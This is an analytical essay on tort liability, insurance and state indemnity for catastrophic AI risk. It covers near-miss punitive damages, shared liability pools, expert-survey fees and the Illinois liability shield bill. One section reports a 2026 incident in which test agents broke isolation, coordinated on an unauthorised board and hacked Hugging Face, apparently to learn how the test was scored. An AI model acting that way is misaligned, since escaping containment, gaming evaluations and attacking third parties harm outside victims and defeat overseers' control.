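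Weil answers that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased. Developers respond to the average award they expect, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This works only for companies that can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $20bn, and juries award $40bn half the time and nothing the other half. A company worth $200bn would pay $20bn on average, but a company worth $20bn would pay only $10bn on average, because it can't pay more than it has.

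Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that companies would respond as Weil hopes, even on average. He expects the estimates to be improvised and vary widely from case to case, and suggests that a developer might find lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. He also thinks courts may struggle to find accidents closely linked to uninsurable risks. He would rather charge developers a fee in advance, set by a survey of experts.

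The developer's own safety tests would be important evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that companies already have reason to avoid investigating their products, because a record of known dangers helps plaintiffs prove that a product caused their injuries and may lead to punitive damages. Near-miss damages would give developers more reason to avoid testing, since one internal test that found a 0.1% chance of catastrophe could cost the developer $20bn. Weil's rule partly addresses this problem, because the jury considers what the developer should have known as well as what it knew. But a jury can more easily punish a developer for ignoring a written warning than for never commissioning the test.

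### What is a life worth in the calculation?

Most of the harm in a catastrophe would probably be deaths, and American tort law puts a low value on them. Weil explained on AXRP that a dead person's estate can usually sue for losses before death, such as hospital bills, and that relatives can sue for their own losses. In almost every state, nobody can sue for the value that the person's life had to that person. Under these rules, a quick and painless extinction would cause no compensable harm, because no relatives would survive.

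Weil doubts that courts would follow the logic that far, but he wants states to change the law. At the roughly $10m per life that federal regulators use, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people would add 100 expected deaths, or $1bn, to N.

The jury would also need to know where uninsurable harm begins. Weil uses $1tn as the threshold in his paper, although he understands that policies now cover at most around $10bn. He suggests starting with a low threshold and letting developers raise it by showing that they can buy more insurance. A developer with $100bn of insurance would pay for harm up to $100bn in the ordinary way, and only larger harms would count towards near-miss damages.

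### The constitutional limit

An award of 100 times the compensatory damages would face a serious constitutional challenge in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury's award of $145m in punitive damages against an insurer, on top of $1m in compensatory damages, violated due process. The Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable.

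In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages in a case with only $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. That decision helps Weil because it let a court consider harm that never happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), where punitive damages were about 100 times compensatory damages, the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. It explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the victims of a $1tn catastrophe would be outside a lawsuit over a smaller accident.

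A limit of nine to one would reduce the award and also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the catastrophe. In the $200m accident, a court could add at most $1.8bn, and a 5% chance of paying this has an expected cost of $90m a year, less than a tenth of the $1bn risk. A precaution that halved the chance of the catastrophe alone would reduce the award under Weil's formula from $20bn to $10bn. Both figures are above the limit, so the developer would still owe $1.8bn and save nothing. A precaution that halved the chance of both accidents would save only $45m a year in punitive damages, far less than it costs.

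Counting the harm actually done gives an award of $1bn, which is more likely to be upheld because it is only five times the compensatory damages. But the developer would then pay for only a twentieth of the risk.

Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow high ratios. His main reply is that a legislature should create the rule. Due process is partly about fair warning, and developers would know from a statute passed in advance what they might have to pay. That would answer the complaint that no company could have foreseen such an award. It is a weaker answer to *Philip Morris*, because a clear warning doesn't make everyone else who was put at risk a party to the lawsuit.

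A statute could also remove the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which state judges have the power to drop but probably won't. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued more than 20 years ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes paying. Courts have not adopted their view, and Weil, who builds on it, does not expect to persuade them either. Many people also see punitive damages as society's way of condemning bad conduct, so imposing them on a company that took reasonable care seems wrong to them.

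Existing law may already allow punitive damages in the worst cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite them if it argued in its defence that it had no way to reduce the risk of terrible behaviour by its model, since it had released the model anyway. In lawsuits over suicides, families allege that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market despite objections from its own safety staff. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A jury that awarded punitive damages in such a case would be punishing the company for its treatment of the person who died, not charging it for a possible catastrophe.

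### Insuring the award

Some states, including California and New York, do not let an insurer pay punitive damages for a company's own misconduct, on the reasoning that a punishment has no effect if somebody else pays for it. The ban makes sense for a company that could pay the award itself, because the company keeps its full incentive to be careful.

If a poorer company has assets of $20bn and faces an award of $40bn, the second $20bn does not deter it. An insurer that had to pay that part would charge a premium for the risk and might demand precautions. Weil favours compulsory insurance partly because insurers are more cautious than AI companies. The policies would need to cover near-miss damages, and a statute that created the damages could require this. The amount of cover insurers can sell would still limit the sums.

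### Paying for harm that did not happen

Rights-based libertarians have another reason to object. The $200m accident injured particular people, and the developer owes them $200m. The remaining $20bn is for a catastrophe that never happened. Epstein and Rothbard both hold people liable for harm they have caused, so neither of their theories supports the extra award.

Nozick's discussion of risk leaves more room for near-miss damages, since one of the rules he considered would make people compensate everyone they put at risk. The developer in the example imposes $1bn of expected harm a year, or about 12 cents for each of the world's eight billion people. Near-miss damages collect this debt in one payment after an accident, which avoids the cost of making billions of small payments every year. And if a risk is serious enough for people to forbid the activity, they may presumably take the milder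 step of allowing it on condition that the developer accepts near-miss damages. The developer would have to know this condition before it began, which is another reason to prefer a statute to a surprise verdict.

This argument might justify taking the money from the developer, but it doesn't explain why the accident's victims should have it. They bore all of the $200m harm but only a tiny share of the risk of catastrophe. Weil would put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. Hanson added in 2024 that the victims should not receive the whole sum, and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". Sharing $20bn among everyone at risk would give each person $2.50, which might cost more than that to deliver. Sharing it among Americans alone would give each about $60 but leave out most of the people at risk.

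Weil regards this mainly as a practical question, since he thinks the purpose of punitive damages is to deter and any compensation is a welcome side effect. A libertarian cannot treat it that way, because if the money goes to a government fund, the award looks very much like a tax on developing AI that only unlucky companies pay.

Luck is another problem. Two developers might run the same risk, and only one would pay $20bn, because its model happened to hurt somebody. Ordinary liability depends on luck too, since a careless driver who hits nobody pays nothing. But a driver who hits somebody pays for what the victim lost, whereas the unlucky developer also pays for the risk it took in the years when nothing happened. On AXRP, Weil compared near-miss damages with the law of attempted murder, which punishes an attacker more severely if he meant to kill, even if the injuries are the same. The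 comparison is of limited help, because the attacker intended a death and the developer did not intend a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the calculation would be. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

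Hugging Face could claim the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems, and perhaps some lost business. Suppose, for illustration, that this came to $20m. A jury using Weil's formula would have to estimate how likely it was, when OpenAI began the test, that its agents would cause something far worse, such as a long failure of the power grid. If the jury put the chance of a $1tn disaster at 0.01% and the chance of a break-in like this one at 10%, the award would be $1bn. A limit of nine times the compensatory damages would reduce it to $180m.

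OpenAI could point out that the agents seemed to have a narrow goal. Weil would answer that this matters only if OpenAI had good reason to be confident of it beforehand. The agents found a way to cooperate when they were supposed to be isolated, which suggests that OpenAI did not know them so well.

Under Hanson's formula, with M at $100m and F at 2, the damages would depend on which conditions the jury found had helped to cause the harm. The AI systems were clearly agents and could do many kinds of task. If only those two conditions helped to cause the harm, OpenAI would owe $480m. If the jury also found that the agents had deceived people and stolen property, and that OpenAI had monitored them negligently, OpenAI would owe $3.84bn.

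Either award would depend on a lawsuit by Hugging Face, though others were also at risk. If the agents had broken in and done no damage, there might have been no lawsuit. The accident also happened during a test of dangerous abilities, which safety advocates want developers to run. A large award might lead developers to isolate their tests better, but it might also lead some of them to run fewer tests.

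### Bills that widen liability

Weil is pessimistic about the politics. He said on AXRP that American legislatures almost always make it harder to sue when they change tort law, and that many state lawmakers are afraid of opposing technology companies. He thinks his idea would have a better chance if public alarm led lawmakers to consider banning or pausing AI development, because making companies pay would then look moderate. Harvard (2026) announced a February talk in which he would propose strict liability, insurance that grows with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

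The bills of 2025 and 2026 that widen liability mostly adopt the most conventional part of this plan. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using their models. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the same year, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Blackburn's draft and the CLAIM Act would also make developers easier to sue. Ramakrishnan observes that the new statutes and bills mostly target harms like those already before the courts, such as suicides that families blame on chatbots.

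The Future of Life Institute's model bill comes closer to addressing Weil's concern because it would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but only after one has happened. If a $1tn disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a developer worth $200bn would expect to pay $200m a year under such a law, a fifth of the harm it expected to cause. A developer worth $20bn would expect to pay $20m.

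## Who bears the losses beyond private cover?

When a developer has used up its assets and insurance, the victims bear the rest of the loss unless a law makes someone else pay. Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts to govern most of frontier AI development until legislatures regulate it more heavily. It gives victims claims only against people responsible for the injury. In the $100bn example, a company worth $20bn with another $20bn of insurance leaves $60bn unpaid. If a million people share the harm equally, each loses $100,000 and recovers $40,000.

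A law could instead make rival developers or the state pay whatever the company cannot. It could also cancel the victims' claim, so that they bear even the part the company could have paid.

### Making rival developers pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, all the other frontier developers should cover the excess. He borrowed the idea from American state insurance guaranty associations, through which the other insurers in a state pay a bankrupt insurer's customers' claims, usually up to a limit. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) had already suggested copying guarantee schemes from financial regulation, but they were concerned with unforeseeable harm, for which courts might hold no one liable.

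Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is, which Friedman suggests estimating from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a similar mix of measures to set each bank's payments.

Suppose that the company worth $20bn has no insurance and causes the $100bn accident, leaving $80bn that it cannot pay. The table divides that $80bn among four invented rivals. The last column shows how much each would save per year on average if the company took the $300m precaution, which halves the 1% yearly risk of the accident.

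| Rival | Share of the excess | Payment after an accident | Average yearly saving from the company's precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $32bn | $160m |
| B | 30% | $24bn | $120m |
| C | 20% | $16bn | $80m |
| D | 10% | $8bn | $40m |

The precaution saves the company only $100m a year, so the company will not pay for it alone. It saves the rivals $400m together, so they would gain by paying the remaining $200m or by pressuring the company. This is why Friedman expects developers to monitor one another. But no single rival saves as much as $200m, so at least two must cooperate, and each would prefer the others to pay.

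Friedman suggests that developers could agree on safety practices and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The insurer could offer more cover to members that took more precautions. Developers would also have more reason to share tools for controlling AI models, because the inventor of a tool would benefit whenever a rival used it.

Friedman's simplest safeguard against moral hazard is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own means, so its owners have as much to lose as they do now. But he doubts that a developer should always have to fail first, because it might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a foreign competitor might buy what was left of it. He would consider letting the rivals pay sooner and treating the money as a loan.

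Rival developers required to share the losses might not have the money. A catastrophe that turned the public against AI would reduce every developer's income and share price just when the rivals had to pay. If a pandemic left one developer owing $1.6tn, sharing the bill could bankrupt several others. The nuclear industry's shared scheme limits what each reactor owner must contribute, which protects the other owners but leaves victims of a large enough accident without full compensation.

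### Collusion and careful rivals

Friedman concedes that his rule would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. The rule itself could make findings of liability rarer, because the whole industry would benefit from defeating the victims' lawsuit. Today an engineer at rival A could testify that the missing precaution was cheap and that her own company used it. Under the rule, her employer would owe $32bn if the victims won, so it would have a strong reason to discourage her from testifying.

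Companies that meet to discuss safety can also agree to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would make these abuses harder to stop. Large developers would also have a good excuse to exclude small ones, since a start-up with $1bn in assets that caused a $100bn accident could leave them to pay the other $99bn.

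The formula could be unfair to careful developers because it counts computing power and revenue but not precautions. A developer that spends $300m a year on precautions would owe the same share as an equally large one that spends nothing. Lawmakers could add precautions to the formula, but somebody would have to judge which ones worked, and insurers already struggle to do that.

A rights-based libertarian will object that the rivals did nothing wrong. Neither Rothbard's theory nor Epstein's gives victims a claim against a company that had nothing to do with the model that harmed them. The best reply is that each rival also imposes a risk of harm it could not pay for. As with near-miss damages, people entitled to forbid such a risk may instead allow it on a condition, in this case that the developer joins the pool. Each member then guarantees the others' debts in return for their guarantee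 of its own.

The pool's guarantee is a fair exchange between developers of similar wealth and riskiness. It is a bad deal for a developer worth $200bn whose worst possible accident would cost $100bn, because that developer can pay for its own accidents and so will never need the guarantee. The law could let such a company leave the pool if it proved it could pay, but the pool would then lose its richest members.

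### Expected bailouts

A government might pay after a catastrophe even if no law required it to. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to refuse relief to the victims of a major disaster. If the government pays only the victims, the company can still lose everything it owns. If it rescues the company, the owners lose less, and owners who expect a rescue have less reason to prevent the accident.

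Suppose a company has $100bn in assets, enough to pay for the whole accident. If it expects no rescue, the $300m precaution saves it $500m a year in expected damages, so it buys the precaution. If its owners think there is an even chance that the government would pay the damages, the precaution saves them only $250m, so they skip it. A company with $50bn in assets that expected no rescue would make the same choice. An expected bailout therefore creates the judgment-proof problem in a company that could pay in full, and worsens it in one that could not.

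A government might plausibly rescue a frontier developer. Friedman's reasons for having rivals bail out a failing developer would also appeal to a government, especially the fear that a foreign competitor might acquire the company's technology. Before an accident, a government might sincerely promise to let the company fail, but afterwards it would have to weigh that promise against losing a major supplier of AI.

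### Trout's compulsory state indemnity

Trout proposes charging developers in advance for the risk that the public already bears. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, a developer would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. In return, the government would indemnify the developer against the disasters the programme covered. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and surveyed experts would estimate how likely it was. If the experts put the chance of a $1tn disaster from a training run at 0.1%, the fee would be $1bn.

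The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but want low fees. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. People then earn money for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

For example, suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of some disaster is above one in a thousand. On average they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do, so "yes" is surprisingly common. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "Yes" scores about 0.41, and "no", at 70% instead of the predicted 80%, scores about −0.13. At $10,000 a point, those who said yes earn about $4,100 each, and those who said no lose about $1,300 each. The full method also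 rewards accurate predictions.

Honest answers score better because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An engineer who has watched a model fail a safety test will suspect that other experts have seen similar failures. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, since many of its members have seen no such test. If she lied and said no, she would expect to score badly. This holds only if she believes that most of the others are answering honestly.

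A $4,100 reward would not persuade a developer facing a $1bn fee to change its answer. Trout suggests much larger rewards, a survey made up mostly of independent experts, or ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. The last option stops a developer from lowering its own fee directly, but gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger, because its answer then affects only its rivals' fees. Trout would also fine developers heavily for colluding, reward whistleblowers, and forbid participants from polling experts just before the survey.

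The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but their honest answers can still set the wrong fee if nearly all of them are wrong about a danger that nobody has seen. Trout says that the available studies agree with the theory but that the method needs more testing.

### When no payout is possible

The fee can make developers safer even if a disaster would leave nobody to receive a payout. Suppose a $300m precaution halves the risk from a training run and reduces the fee from $1bn to $500m. The developer spends $300m to save $500m, so it takes the precaution whether the company is worth $20bn or $200bn. It also pays the fee before anything goes wrong, when it still has the money.

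A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. A tax on smoke gives a factory a reason to pollute less even if the government pays nothing to the people who breathe the smoke. In the same way, Trout's fee could discourage developers from risking human extinction, even though neither a government nor a company could pay compensation afterward.

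This works only if precautions lower the fee, but Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power. He criticises the nuclear scheme because its indemnity fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, which gave the owner no reason to be careful once the plant's size was set. A fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw. To avoid it, the survey would need to ask about individual developers' precautions, and the experts would need to know enough about those precautions to answer.

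Trout recommends spending the fees on AI programmes that benefit the public, including the safety research that developers need to reduce their risks. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more money to those with more contributors. Under the formula he recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1m each, the project would receive $16m, including $12m from the government, while a single contribution of $4m would attract no government money. The formula favours research that helps many developers, but one donor could draw extra government money by posing as several.

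Money spent on research is not available for victims, so taxpayers would have to pay for most of a catastrophe. A $1tn bill would come to about $3,000 per person in the United States. Libertarians will object that the government would be forcing people to pay for harm they did not cause. The best reply is that taxpayers would probably pay anyway through a bailout, and Trout's scheme at least charges developers first and gives them a reason to prevent the disaster.

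Libertarians can answer that one unjust bailout does not justify promising another. The government could keep the fees in a fund and pay victims only from that fund, but at $1bn a year it would take a thousand years to collect $1tn. The fee itself is easier to defend. Nozick considered making people pay everyone they put at risk, though that money would go to those at risk and not to researchers.

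*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a smaller role for the state. Private companies would bear the first layers of loss and the government would absorb the rest, which might stop insurers from suddenly withdrawing cover. The paper argues that the government could demand something in return for this backing, and notes that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest surplus. The surplus is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because no nuclear accident has cost more than the private insurance covers.

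### The Illinois liability shield

SB 3444, the Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, would have left even more of the loss with victims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill was formally titled, defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to happen in one of two ways:

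- Someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100m in computing power. The developer of such a model would not be liable for a critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and, at release, publish a report on the model's safety tests. The protocol had to describe how the developer tested for danger, but the bill set no minimum level of safety. A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety rules or by letting a federal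 agency test its models.

The shield would have protected careless developers from claims they could easily pay. A developer that negligently released a model that broke into computers by itself and did $900m of damage could owe the full $900m. If the damage reached $1bn, it could owe nothing. In the $100bn example, a company that qualified for the shield would save nothing by taking the precaution, even if it could pay for the whole accident.

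Camryn Cutinello, reporting on a state Senate hearing, described SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI supported the bill as a step towards consistent safety rules across the states. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits of developers' safety plans. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass.

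In May OpenAI told the state Senate that it did not support the liability shield. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, saying that the company had backed the bill for its other provisions and had been "silent" on the shield. The bill missed its final deadline, and on 22 May the Senate returned it to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

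A week later both houses passed SB 315, which requires large developers to report on the risks of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Bill Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, became a co-sponsor the day it passed. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in July.

A rights-based libertarian will object that a liability shield takes away a claim that belongs to the victims. The nuclear liability cap does this too, but it gives victims access to money from the whole industry in exchange, whereas SB 3444 offered them no fund.

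Rothbard would probably say that if a terrorist uses an AI model to make a virus, the victims never had a claim against the developer, because the terrorist is the one who attacked them. This argument fails when a model acts by itself, because there is no other wrongdoer to sue. The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) would not let a developer defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

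### Ball's certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year and certify those that met its standards. A certified developer would not be protected if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would cover only misuse, so people defrauded by a model that escaped during a test could still sue.

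Ball worries that developers would choose the most lenient body. If a body ignored its members' failures, the government could revoke its licence and all its members would lose their protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless bodies. But if one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose most developers to lawsuits at once. The government might hesitate to do that, just as it might hesitate to let a large developer fail.

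He defends the shield by comparing AI with other technologies that people use for almost everything. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody expects an electricity company to pay for crimes its customers commit with computers. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that a developer could foresee almost any crime, and no company could pay for them all. He also objects that juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, and that victims would sue the richest company involved, whether or not it was most to blame.

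The telephone comparison is weaker when the model gives its user a dangerous ability, because a telephone company does not teach fraudsters how to cheat people. An amateur might learn from a model how to make a virus, for example. The developer can test for that ability before release and try to block it.

Ball also says that victims receive only about half the money paid out in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his plan does not include one.

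How much compensation the liability shield takes from victims, relative to their losses, depends on the size of the disaster. If a hacker with $50,000 uses a model to do $5bn of damage, a rich developer could pay for all of it, but under the shield the victims can collect only from the hacker. After a pandemic, even a rich developer could pay only a small fraction of the damage, so the shield would take away much less relative to each victim's loss. For a disaster that large, annual audits might do more good than the threat of a lawsuit, provided the auditors could recognise a dangerous model.

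Ball would consider limiting the shield to incidents below some level of harm, such as $500m of property damage. Above that level, developers might lose their protection, or courts might presume that they had taken reasonable care until victims proved otherwise. SB 3444 would instead have protected developers only when the harm was very large. If Ball's shield ended completely at $500m, the victims of the $5bn attack could still sue the developer.

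Libertarians can object that developers join voluntarily, while the people who lose their right to sue have no choice. Ball's best reply is that the person who misused the model did the harm. This reply is more convincing here than it was for SB 3444, because there is always another wrongdoer and developers remain liable for their own recklessness and for models that escape. But it will not satisfy a libertarian who thinks that a developer who carelessly gives a stranger the means to kill people shares responsibility for the deaths. On that view, the certificate releases the developer from a duty to compensate people who never agreed to give up their claims.

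California has adopted part of a similar idea. A 2025 version of the state's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The governor signed a later version in September 2026. According to the California Senate, it sets up voluntary assessments by independent organisations from January. It is unclear whether the defence survived. By contrast, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability that autumn for companies whose advanced models people misuse.

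## Do insurance requirements respect libertarian rights better than bans do?

Libertarians who reject liability shields because such shields take away victims' claims still have to decide how to protect those claims before an accident. The state could ban a dangerous activity, ban it only for companies that could not pay for the harm, or do nothing until somebody sues. An insurance requirement seems to combine the advantages of a ban and a lawsuit, because it gives victims someone to collect from and leaves companies free to act once they are insured.

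The case for insurance has five premises:

1. People whom a company harms have a right to compensation, which they may enforce.
2. That right is worth little if the company cannot pay.
3. People may therefore demand proof, before the company acts, that it could pay.
4. A company that finds cover may go ahead, whereas a ban stops every company.
5. If two rules protect the same right, the less restrictive one is better.

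Rights-based libertarians do not choose rules by how much total freedom they leave, so they need another reason to prefer the less restrictive rule. Nozick's account of self-defence provides one. He held that a defender may use no more force than it takes to repel an attack, and may never do more harm than f(H) + r·H, where H is the harm threatened, f(H) is at least as large as H, and r runs from 0 for a blameless attacker to 1 for a fully responsible one. If similar limits apply to people who face a risk, neighbours may act even against a careful company, but they may not close it if proof of insurance would protect them equally well.

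### Compensation and consent

Few libertarians deny that people may collect damages from whoever injures them. But people also have a right not to be injured, and payment does not cancel the wrong. Warren quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who said that an agreed price makes an exchange permissible, while compensation only tries to restore what the victim lost. An insured company therefore has no more right to injure people than an uninsured one.

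A rule that lets a company act first and pay later also favours the company. Suppose it would pay a town up to $50m for permission to use some land, and the townspeople would accept $5m. If they bargained, the price could be anywhere between those figures. If the company may use the land and compensate the townspeople afterwards, it owes only the $5m that leaves them no worse off, and it keeps the $45m gain. Nozick thought this an unfair and arbitrary way to divide the benefits of an exchange. Insurance does not correct this, because a liability policy covers damages, not a share of the profits.

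However, an AI developer cannot bargain with everyone whom its model might harm. Nozick accepted that some acts are worth allowing even when it is impossible to find or reach everyone affected, provided that those people are compensated. He found no precise rule for when this is so, and asked, for example, whether a search that used up the entire national income of the United States would count as impossible or just very expensive. A ban would prevent developers from acting without people's consent, but the same argument would justify banning all aircraft. When it is impossible to ask for consent, compensation may be the most that the law can secure.

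### What is a claim worth against a company that cannot pay?

Rabinowitz points out that the victim of a poor driver can sue him, make him sell his car, and take part of his wages until he has paid in full. A claim against a poor person may therefore be worth a good deal eventually. A company that goes bankrupt and closes has no future earnings to take, and its shareholders do not have to pay its debts. The premise that a claim is worth little if the injurer cannot pay is therefore more convincing for companies than for individuals. But even a claim against a bankrupt company is seldom worthless, because victims can demand a share of whatever it has left.

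Insurance can supply the rest only if an insurer's money is as good as the company's. Handfield gives a reason to think it is. If a debtor owes $100,000, a court may make him hand over that much in banknotes, but most people would think it grossly unjust to make him the creditor's slave until he had worked off the debt. Part of the difference is that one banknote can replace another, while nothing replaces freedom of movement. Handfield calls rights like the right to a banknote "exchangeable". The right to damages is mostly exchangeable, so victims lose little if someone else pays them. By the same argument, insurance is a poor way to protect rights to things that money cannot replace, such as life.

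### Security for a debt that may never exist

Nozick's discussion of war suggests an answer to followers of Rothbard, who would object that a company owes nothing before an accident. He imagined a country about to spin a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of a war on its neighbour. He thought the neighbour could act in self-defence, but could not attack a country that was building up its army, even if that country was just as likely to attack later. The cases differ because the army would hurt nobody unless its government later decided to do wrong, while the wheel could do damage without any further decision.

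A training run from which a model might escape by itself resembles the wheel, because once the run has started, harm can follow without another wrongful decision by the developer. If people may use force to stop the wheel, they may presumably take the milder step of demanding proof of insurance. A company that stores a dangerous model safely, but might one day release it carelessly, is more like the country with the growing army. On this reasoning, the state could require insurance when the company released the model, but not while the model was in storage.

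A libertarian can defend compulsory cover for accidents and escapes more easily than for misuse by other people. Nozick's tentative principle would also protect someone who published the plans of a bank's alarm system, because the plans are harmless unless somebody decides to rob the bank. A general-purpose model that could help a stranger make a virus is similar. Nozick did say that acts with no purpose except to help wrongdoers were the clearest candidates for a ban. He also denied that a wrongdoer's guilt leaves no responsibility for others, since a person who persuaded him to act may deserve punishment too. But a model has many legitimate uses, and its developer has not persuaded anyone to commit a crime.

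Even if people may forbid an activity, they may not set whatever conditions they like for allowing it. Nozick argued that a writer who comes across a secret while researching a book may charge the person concerned for leaving it out, but only as much as she would lose in royalties, not the most that person would pay for silence. By the same reasoning, the public should not charge a developer the most the developer would pay to avoid a ban. An insurance requirement meets this objection better than a large licence fee does, because victims receive only what the developer would owe them anyway.

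### Punishing the harmless

Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of an accident each year for 20 years. About 82 of them will have no accident in that time. If the state closes or fines those without insurance, most of the companies it punishes would have hurt nobody.

Nozick pointed out that every legal system that forbids private justice also restrains people who might prove harmless. The victim of a theft might find the right man and punish him fairly, but the state stops her because other people who tried this would make mistakes. If it is always unjust to restrain people who might prove harmless, even a minimal state is unjust. Anarchists such as Rothbard can accept that conclusion. A libertarian who believes in a minimal state but objects to compulsory insurance has to show how it differs from the ban on private justice.

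The objection is an argument for relying on lawsuits. It also doesn't support a ban, which would stop all 100 companies, including those that could pay.

### When nobody will sell the cover

Under an insurance requirement, a company can go ahead only if it can find enough cover. If the law makes a company worth $20bn prove that it could pay $100bn, and insurers will sell at most $20bn of cover, the company has to close. Nozick made the same point about any rule that allows an injury only if the injurer pays for it. If nobody could pay, he wrote, such acts "in effect" would "be unallowed".

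A requirement that a company cannot meet still differs from a ban, because the company may find a way to comply without a change in the law. It might raise another $80bn from investors, or limit what its model can do until the worst accident would cost $40bn and $20bn of insurance would be enough. For a company with no willing investors and no technical way to limit its model, the requirement is a ban.

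Insurers refuse to cover activities that are too dangerous, but they also refuse when they cannot estimate the risk or when one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. A rule requiring full cover would probably have kept the American nuclear industry from starting in the 1950s, even if a serious accident had been almost impossible. Libertarians have good reason not to let the amount insurers are willing to cover decide what other people have a right to do.

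Nozick thought a society should allow a polluting activity if the people who benefit from it would pay enough to compensate those it hurts. Airline passengers, for example, might have to pay through their fares for soundproofing houses near an airport and for any remaining fall in the houses' value. An AI developer's activity fails a similar test if its customers will not pay prices that cover a fair insurance premium. If no insurer quotes a price, nobody has carried out the test.

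Lawmakers could instead require only as much cover as insurers will sell. The company would then stay open with $20bn of insurance, but after a $100bn accident the victims would receive 40 cents for each dollar they lost. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between requiring enough cover to protect every victim, which would close the company, and letting it operate with most of the loss uncovered. The choice should depend partly on how likely the accident is. A lorry driver might hit a fuel depot and destroy half a town, but hardly anyone would drive a lorry if drivers needed cover for the worst accident they could cause. Lawmakers can reasonably require full cover only for risks serious enough to forbid, so a libertarian still has to decide which risks those are.

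### Who can afford to comply?

Rabinowitz's complaint that wealth should not decide how much risk people may impose also applies to an insurance requirement, which might allow a large developer to train a model but forbid a small one from training an identical model. If the requirement were $100bn, a developer with $200bn in assets could meet it without an insurer, while a start-up worth $1bn would need $99bn of cover.

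A defender of the rule can reply that the two companies impose different risks. A court can make the large company compensate its neighbours for a loss, but nobody will compensate the small company's neighbours, so wealth affects what may happen to the victims. This reply works for burned houses and stolen money. But if an accident would kill the neighbours, both companies expose them to the same loss, and the rule gives the richer company an unearned privilege.

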